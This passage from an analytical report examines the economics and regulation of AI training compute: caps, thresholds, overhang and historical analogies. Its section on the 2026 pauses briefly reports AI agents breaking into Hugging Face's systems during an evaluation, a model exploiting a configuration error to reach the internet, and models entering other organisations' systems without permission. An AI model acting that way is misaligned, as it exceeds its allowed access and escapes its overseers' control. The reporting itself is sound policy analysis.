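A government could pay for training even if customers and investors would not. It might want a stronger model for defence or intelligence, or to keep another country from having the best one. The United States and China could both easily afford the largest run known as of July 2026, which would cost about $1.4 billion at the rents used earlier.

There is little public evidence that the US or Chinese government pays for training runs of this size. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military and other government uses of AI. The combined limit of $800 million is about 1% of what OpenAI alone expected to spend in 2026. China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, in early 2025, but it invests across the industry. Secret programmes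 may exist. Governments also help with land, electricity and chip factories, which can lower the price of compute without adding a buyer for larger runs.

Government spending may not respond to price the way spending by rival companies does. If two governments compete for the most capable model, the contest model applies to them too, and the elasticity is one. If a government wants a model for one particular job, it can pay less for the same run when compute gets cheaper, and the elasticity is close to zero.

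State rivalry can even reduce spending on training. American export controls might make Chinese developers pay three times as much per FLOP as American developers, the highest estimate based on the H20's price. If they did, a contest between two otherwise equal sides would become uneven, and each would spend a quarter less than if both paid the American price.

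## Limits on training compute while its price falls

A developer that holds back alone risks losing ground to its rivals, so people who want smaller training runs mostly ask governments to limit them. So far, governments have only set thresholds above which developers must meet extra requirements, and have not banned runs above a certain size.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents. The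 largest of these developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

None of these laws forbids a run because of its size. The largest run known as of July 2026 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones.

A compute threshold can trigger much heavier duties without capping training. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill under which developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Fines for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. A rule that requires official approval before training comes closer to a cap, and becomes one if the authority refuses every application.

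### Proposals for a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft treaty that borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025) proposes limits meant to keep anyone from building AI that could replace humans generally. The full essay, *Keep the Future Human*, gives the example of a 10^27 FLOP cap on training, only twice the largest known run. It also limits running a model to 10^20 FLOP a second, which is about 250,000 Nvidia H200s at the useful speed assumed earlier. The US government would ask companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips made there to stop any run that might exceed the cap.

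The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the largest known run. Even DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

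The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other's compliance. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP on one such cluster would take about two years. Countries that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members could then disrupt their projects by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

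In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that includes a temporary cap on training compute. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the pause but doesn't give a compute threshold. Under the bill, people who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

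Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by a system's capabilities rather than by FLOP.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November. They will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, but need 60 senators to end a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. President Trump opposes binding limits. The accord he signed with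 six technology companies in September commits them to voluntary controls and audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

No government seems to have adopted a cap on training compute by December 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill seeks to ban superintelligence. Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on artificial general intelligence in November, covering technology "vastly outperforming any human" that can improve itself. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, told Indiana Public Media for *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city can't currently enforce it because experts disagree about where that threshold is. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to banning drugs that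 are "too strong". A limit set in FLOP avoids this problem because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it.

### What a fixed cap does

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP binds every developer. An H200 that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second needs 6.9 million chip-hours for the largest lawful run, which costs about $28 million at $4 an hour. If the price of compute then falls 30% a year for five years, the cost is

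$28 million × 0.7^5 = $4.7 million

The table follows such a cap over the five years. Its estimate of how many organisations could afford the run assumes that 100 can now and that the number able to spend a given sum is inversely proportional to that sum, which is roughly how firm sizes are distributed.

| Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest lawful run | $28 million | $4.7 million |
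| Organisations able to afford it | 100 | About 600 |
| Such runs that $1.4 billion buys | 50 | About 300 |
| Size of a run with today's methods that would do as well | 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The cap prevents any rebound in the size of the largest run, and spending on that run falls by 83%. But a developer that would have paid $1.4 billion for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP still wants it, and would want a larger one at the lower price. It can instead spend the money on serving customers, experiments or more runs at the cap, so total computing use may keep growing.

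The last row assumes that methods improve threefold a year, so after five years a run of fixed size would be as effective as one with 3^5, or 243, times as much compute using today's methods. After about three and a half years, a run at the cap of 10^25 FLOP would match the largest one known today and cost about $8 million. The assumed rate is probably too fast, because developers find new methods partly through large experiments, which the cap would forbid. Also, according to Gundlach and colleagues, most past gains came from methods that help more at larger scale, so a run limited to 10^25 FLOP would miss part of the benefit.

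Even so, a fixed cap limits the size of runs much better than it limits what models can do. As the price falls, regulators also have more developers to watch. If the duties in the European law cost a developer $2 million, they would add 7% to the cost of a run at the threshold today and over 40% after five years. Small developers might prefer to stay just below the threshold.

### Lowering the cap, limiting chips and counting more compute

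A regulator could lower the cap as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 4.1 × 10^22 after five years to keep the best legal model at the same level. At the lower price of compute, a run of that size would cost only about $19,000, so enforcement would have to reach universities, small companies and eventually hobbyists.

Scher and colleagues see the same problem with their limit on unmonitored chips. If that limit had to shrink threefold a year, it would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually exceed it. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that can't be planned for. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. They therefore also want to restrict research on better methods,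 though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions would probably affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only known methods.

The Sanders and Casar bill would let the head of the new department change the definition of advanced AI as technology progressed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Officials could use this power to lower the limit, but a later administration could also raise it until it no longer affected anyone.

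Governments could also limit hardware, which is easier to see than a training run. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt new data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). According to Landes, American voters passed about 33 local measures against data centres in November, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

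A halt to data center construction would slow the growth of total computing but do little to limit the largest run for some years. Final runs use a small share of a developer's research compute, so the developer could make them several times larger on its existing chips by giving up experiments. Developers could also replace old chips with better ones in the same buildings, as far as their electricity supply allows.

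The limit on permitted clusters in the MIRI agreement is less exposed to this, because it counts computing power and applies wherever the chips are. But cheaper compute still weakens it, because many more people could own a permitted cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. After five years of 30% price falls, the same computing power would cost $84,000. A group that secretly linked 50 permitted clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, if slow connections between sites didn't slow the training.

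Developers might also get around a cap by splitting training into stages. If the cap counted only pre-training, they could keep increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning. *Keep the Future Human* would prevent this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, toward the finished model's total. If a model is trained on a larger model's output, the larger model's compute counts too. In the earlier example of three successive versions of a model, the last counts as 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so a fourth, with another 2 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, would exceed the cap of 10^27. A developer that always built on its previous model would therefore eventually reach the cap even if no single stage grew.

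These counting rules leave out discarded experiments. This seems reasonable, since a failed experiment does not by itself make any model more dangerous. But a developer could run thousands of experiments to find better methods and then use those methods in one lawful run. If the cap included experiments, it would limit a company's whole research budget, and the company could split into several firms in response.

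### Whether FLOP measure the danger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute makes a good first filter because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. They don't think regulators should rely on it alone to decide which models are risky. Hooker (2024) is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. If so, a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

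GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute, which supports Hooker's point. Her objection matters more for a cap than for a threshold. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the model's developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap would prevent the model from being trained. Supporters of a cap reply that nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, so a crude, low limit is safer than a precise test after training. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit for this reason.

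### The overhang argument

Some people oppose a cap on training compute because they think lifting it would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. While the cap is in force, chips improve and accumulate, creating unused capacity called an overhang. When the cap ends, developers can use all of that capacity at once, and models may improve in months by as much as they would otherwise have improved over years, leaving less time to study each step.

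Suppose a cap holds the largest run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP for five years, and runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. The gap is then

4^5 = 1,024

A tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from test results. A thousandfold increase would therefore add about 1.2, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better methods would not add to this gain, because developers could already use them under the cap.

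But closing the whole gap in one run would cost about $240 billion, even after compute prices had fallen 30% a year. It would also take about 54 million H200s running for nine months, about 30 times OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that again spent $1.4 billion could make its run only six times larger, for a gain of 0.3.

The jump would probably fall between these figures, depending on how fast the supply of AI chips grows during the cap. If the total computing power of AI chips sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would be almost 100 times larger after five years. A cap on single training runs probably wouldn't slow that growth much, because final runs use a small part of all AI computing. An energy limit or a halt to data centres would slow it, leaving a smaller overhang.

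A government could also raise the cap in steps. If it allowed fourfold growth each year, training runs would grow at their old pace again, but from a later start. A government can do this only if it lifts the cap deliberately. Under the MIRI agreement, the more serious danger is that a country breaks out of the agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that it could then move quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a country by a decade or more, but they decided against this so that people could keep using existing models.

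Other technologies offer only weak evidence of how quickly AI would catch up after a cap on training compute was lifted. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts found no clear case in which progress stopped, restarted and then jumped back to its earlier trend. This suggests that catching up usually takes time, because organisations have to rebuild skills and solve problems one after another. Critics can object that few technologies have been paused, and that their inputs rarely kept getting cheaper during the pause as quickly as chips do. Under a cap, AI developers would also keep their staff and train many models below the limit, so they could probably scale up faster than an industry that had shut down.

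### The pauses of 2026

Developers limited their own training in 2026 for security reasons, not cost. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra*. It noted that the summer pause had not halted all research.

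A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

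According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft. It had also suspended some higher-risk training exercises after its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

All of these measures changed when training happened, but no public evidence shows that any of them changed the size of a run. If runs grow fivefold a year, an 11-day delay postpones growth of about 5%, and a one-month delay about 14%. A developer that kept its original release date might instead have shortened the run, and shortening a nine-month run by one month would remove a ninth of its FLOP. Neither company has published the planned or actual size of the runs it delayed.

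OpenAI's new safeguards may have a more lasting effect than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If generating attempts takes 72% of the time in a reinforcement learning run, as RollPacker found for maths tasks, monitoring makes the run about 14% more expensive. This increase offsets about four months of recent improvement in chips.

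Some executives have offered to go further if others do too. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar offer in February and called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier". In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, admitting outside evaluators is the only part of that plan Anthropic will carry out alone.

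An agreed limit on how fast training runs grow would not necessarily stop spending on them from rising as computing gets cheaper. If developers agreed to at most double the compute in their largest runs each year, while chips delivered 49% more compute per dollar, they could still raise spending on those runs by about a third a year. Spending would fall only if the agreed growth rate were slower than the improvement in chips. If runs could grow by only 20% a year, for example, spending would fall by about a fifth a year.

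## Technologies whose largest units stopped growing

The largest training runs have kept growing since the first modern language models, so AI's history can't show how such growth ends. Several older technologies also came in ever larger units as they got cheaper, until the largest units stopped growing. In most of these cases, people's use of the technology kept increasing afterward.

### Power-station turbines

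The best-documented case is the steam turbine, which drives the generator in a power station. Hirsh and Sovacool report in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that Chicago's electricity company installed a 5-megawatt unit in 1905, a 12-megawatt unit in 1911 and a 208-megawatt unit by 1929. Other American companies reached 1,000 megawatts in 1965 and 1,300 in 1972. The record unit size grew 260-fold in 67 years, or about 9% a year. The price households paid for a kilowatt-hour fell from 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, both in 2004 money.

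Larger units cost less per megawatt. Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, cites an engineers' rule of thumb that 1% more capacity adds about 0.6% to equipment cost. Doubling a unit's capacity therefore multiplies its cost by 2^0.6, or 1.52, so each megawatt costs 24% less.

In generating units above 1,000 megawatts, turbine blades became distorted and furnaces had problems, so managers went back to smaller units they trusted. Gordon analysed almost all American fossil-fuel power plants operating between 1948 and 1987, and telephoned managers of plants with unusually high or low productivity. He concluded that equipment makers had reached a technological frontier, and that environmental rules mattered less. In their first full year, new plants ran at 62% of capacity in 1963–67, 48% in 1968–72 and 42% in 1973–77. The 1973 oil crisis can explain only the later part of that fall. In a 1989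 book, Hirsh argues that most managers didn't recognise, or didn't want to believe, how serious the technical problems were.

Growth in American electricity use slowed from 7% a year before 1973 to 2.4% over the next thirty years, which was still enough to double consumption. With demand growing more slowly, a huge new plant would have had idle capacity when it opened, while a small one was quicker to build and put less money at risk. A 1978 law also encouraged small plants that sold electricity and used their leftover heat in industry.

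Electricity stopped getting cheaper, so turbines are not a clean example of a broken rebound. Larger turbines had helped lower its price, and the end of their growth removed one source of further price cuts. Compute is different because chips can keep getting cheaper even if nobody trains a larger model.

The size record has hardly moved since. NS Energy's *Pingshan thermal power plant phase two* describes a 1,350-megawatt Chinese unit as one of the world's biggest, though it is only 4% larger than the American record of 1972. It came online in April 2022, according to the trade magazine POWER. POWER's *double reheat* gives its net efficiency as 49.37%, compared with about 40% for the best plants of the 1960s. So engineers kept improving turbines for half a century without making them much larger. AI developers might similarly use better training methods to improve their models without making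 training runs much larger.

Nuclear reactors reached their limit faster. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, compared the growth of nine technologies and found that most began with decades of experiments with small units. Western countries built more than 775 coal units over fifty years before any reached a tenth of the eventual maximum size, compared with 25 reactors over ten years. Wilson thinks this haste contributed to the complexity that later made large reactors more expensive and held back the industry.

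AI developers also have the advantage of doing many small experiments before a large run. But at fivefold growth a year, training runs become 260 times larger in about three and a half years, so developers have much less time than the turbine makers had to notice that size is causing problems.

### Ships and aircraft

Until the mid-1950s, the Suez Canal limited the size of oil tankers. When the 1956 crisis closed the canal, shipowners built larger tankers to make the longer voyage around Africa worthwhile, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2020). The record size passed 100,000 tons in 1959, double the record four years earlier. It reached 565,000 tons in 1979 with a tanker that Hackett's *Limits of economies of scale* calls the largest ship ever built. By 2015, the largest tankers in use could carry only about 442,000 tons, according to the International Transport Forum's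 *The Impact of Mega-Ships*.

Shipowners stopped wanting larger tankers because the oil market changed. Fesharaki and Isaak's *Oil Transport* reports that tanker orders peaked in 1973, when most were for very large ships, and that owners later ordered smaller ones. Large tankers still carried oil cheaply. Fesharaki and Isaak thought they would remain useful in the fleets of governments that could fix the size of each cargo, which suggests that other owners had trouble filling them. The world now burns far more oil than it did in 1979, but nobody has built a larger tanker since.

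The largest tanker appeared six years after tanker orders peaked. A record-size training run could likewise reflect the demand its developer expected when it ordered the chips, even if demand has weakened since.

Container ships kept growing even as the benefits of size shrank. Between about 2005 and 2015, the capacity of the largest ships doubled, which cut the cost of the ship per container by about a third. The International Transport Forum estimated that the newest generation, which carried about 19,000 containers, saved only a sixth to a quarter as much as the previous increase in size. About 60% of that saving came from more efficient engines designed for lower speeds.

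Shipping companies ordered larger ships because each feared that its rivals would have lower costs. They didn't pay the full cost, because ports had to deepen their channels, strengthen their quays and buy taller cranes, often with public money. The International Transport Forum put these extra costs very roughly at $400 million a year. A lack of necessary infrastructure, such as deep enough ports, may therefore not stop growth if somebody else pays to build it. AI developers that rely on others to build power lines could behave the same way.

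Passenger aircraft grew quickly in size and then almost stopped growing. According to Wilson, Boeing's 707 carried 110 to 140 passengers in 1958, and the much larger 747 followed in 1969. The Airbus A380 of 2007 could carry at least 555, but its total engine power was only slightly greater than that of earlier large aircraft. Airbus delivered the last A380 in 2021, even though air travel had grown greatly since the 747 was introduced.

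Wilson's data suggest that the largest unit can lose importance when customers want different things. The average new unit then grows more slowly than the largest, because only some customers have any use for the largest. The aircraft market is partly like this, since a short route with few passengers doesn't need a 747. When all customers want much the same thing, as with nuclear power, the average grows along with the largest. AI would resemble aircraft if accounting and customer service needed only modest models while research needed the best one.

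### Computers and optical fibre

The economist William Nordhaus, cited by Epoch AI, found that the cost of a computation, after inflation, fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy's output by 2000, then fell to about 0.6% even as prices kept falling. Epoch tentatively attributes the drop in spending to saturated demand.

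The fall in computing's share required only a small change in the response to price. Suppose a dollar bought twice as much computing every two and a half years, the rate Epoch found for graphics chips, throughout the 25 years after 2000. A dollar then bought about 1,000 times as much by the end. Since computing's share of output fell by 40%, the amount of computing bought rose about 600-fold relative to the size of the economy. The implied elasticity is

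ln 600 / ln 1,000 = 0.93

This ratio is naive and has the same faults as the one for training runs. Total spending still grew because the economy did. But the ratio shows that an elasticity just below one is enough to reduce computing's share of the economy for decades. The largest machines were unaffected, and governments and companies kept building faster supercomputers throughout.

In the fibre-optic bust, revenue per strand of fibre "went to zero" while traffic kept growing, according to Divergent Compute. The newsletter gives no source for its figures, but arithmetic shows how such a glut could last. If traffic doubled every year and dense wavelength-division multiplexing suddenly let each fibre carry ten times as much, existing cable would be enough for more than three years, or almost seven with a hundredfold increase. Companies that had borrowed to lay more cable had to repay their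 loans in the meantime.

A glut of AI chips would probably clear sooner than the fibre glut did, because fibre stays useful for decades, whereas chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones arrive. The fibre companies' collapse didn't end technical progress, so it is a precedent for a pause in spending rather than a permanent limit on the size of training runs.

### How often efficiency has reduced total use

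*Can Efficiency Improvements Reduce Resource Consumption?* (Dahmus, 2014) covers ten activities over long periods: making pig iron, aluminium and nitrogen fertiliser; generating electricity from coal, oil and gas; rail freight; air travel; driving; and home refrigeration. For each, it compares how fast the activity grew with how fast its efficiency improved. If people fly 5% more each year and aircraft use 2% less fuel per passenger-kilometre each year, total fuel use still rises by about 3% a year.

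Over the long run, demand grew faster than efficiency in all ten activities, and the use of energy resources rose substantially. Dahmus found a few periods of about a decade in which efficiency grew as fast as demand or faster. These occurred when governments required greater efficiency, prices put pressure on users, or an industry was in upheaval. Price pressure presumably means that energy had become more expensive, whereas a broken rebound requires it to have become cheaper.

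This record supports the expectation that AI's total use of computing will keep rising, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the past increases. Populations and incomes grew over the same periods, and people would have flown and driven more anyway. The record also provides little evidence about the size of the largest training run. Coal power and air travel, two of Dahmus's ten activities, used more energy in the long run even though their largest units almost stopped growing.

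### What stopped the growth

The table matches the causes in these older cases with possible causes in AI.

| Cause | Older case | What followed | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering limits | Turbines above 1,000 megawatts | Size stalled for fifty years, while efficiency improved | Difficulty of moving data among very many chips |
| Missing complement | Tankers too large for the Suez Canal | Owners sailed around Africa and built larger ships | Shortage of text, or of tasks with reliable scores |
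| Saturated demand | Computers after 2000 | Spending grew more slowly than the economy | Customers who don't need a smarter model |
| Lost funding | Optical fibre | Traffic kept growing | Investors who stop covering losses |
| Regulation | The 1978 law that favoured small power plants | Small plants multiplied | Compute cap |
| Switch to smaller units | Power plants and tankers after the 1970s | Total use rose | More inference, experiments and specialised models |

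The regulation row is the weakest match, because the 1978 law encouraged small plants but did not forbid large ones. None of these cases shows what happens when a government bans units above a certain size.

Growth often stopped for several reasons at once. Within about a decade, American power companies faced unreliable large turbines, slower growth in demand and expensive borrowing, and the record turbine size has barely increased since. Shipowners faced a single obstacle, the Suez Canal, and overcame it within a few years. These are too few cases to establish a rule, but they suggest that AI developers could overcome a shortage of text more easily if it did not coincide with weak demand and scarce money.

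### How a training run differs from a machine

A turbine's output is used up, but a trained model can be copied without limit. This difference affects the comparison in two opposite ways.

Two 650-megawatt turbines produce as much electricity as one 1,300-megawatt turbine, so a power company that chooses smaller units loses only the cost advantage of larger ones. Two small AI models don't combine into a more capable one, although having a model make many attempts can sometimes make up for its size. If a job needs a more capable model than any that exists, training more of the existing kind isn't enough. The switch to smaller units is therefore less likely in AI where customers need the best model, but easy where they don't.

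A power company with twice as many customers can build a second turbine of the same size, whereas an AI developer can serve new customers with copies of its existing model. But a larger market makes improving that model more valuable. If a model's value to each customer grows with the logarithm of its training compute, doubling the number of similar customers doubles the size of the most profitable training run. Tanker owners had no similar reason to build larger ships once they struggled to fill existing ones.

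A training run is more like designing an aircraft than building one, since the manufacturer pays for the design once and spreads the cost over every copy it sells. The comparison is loose, because each additional aircraft is expensive to build and rivals can't copy one cheaply. Optical fibre is the closest match for a model that rivals have already equalled. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more traffic costs little, so competition can push the price down until nobody recovers the original investment. A model's price can't fall quite as far, because serving it uses chips.

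### How the choice of cases can mislead

Looking only at technologies whose largest units stopped growing leaves out those whose units kept growing. Container ships were still getting larger in 2015, when shipping companies had ordered vessels that could carry 21,100 containers. The largest wind turbines made by the Danish company Vestas grew from 0.7 to 3 megawatts between 1997 and 2002, and Wilson thought wind turbines were still far from their limit.

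Wilson's sample partly avoids the bias of choosing technologies because they had stalled. Even in that sample, coal units, reactors and oil refineries had largely stopped growing by the late 1970s. But Wilson left out solar panels and mobile phones because they were too early in their development to show a complete pattern. That was reasonable for studying whole life cycles, but it tilts the sample towards mature technologies, and AI may not be one.

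The energy cases are also not independent. Turbines, refineries, reactors and tankers all stopped growing within about a decade of each other, when oil prices jumped and economic growth slowed, so they may be closer to one observation of a severe shock than to four observations of how technologies mature.

Whether a technology's largest units have stopped growing can also depend on what counts as a unit. Wilson distinguishes wind turbines from wind farms, which grew from a few megawatts to several hundred by using both more turbines and larger ones. A power station can likewise keep growing after its turbines stop getting larger. The same ambiguity arises in AI when a developer builds each version of a model on the last one, because the unit could be the training for one version or for all of them combined.
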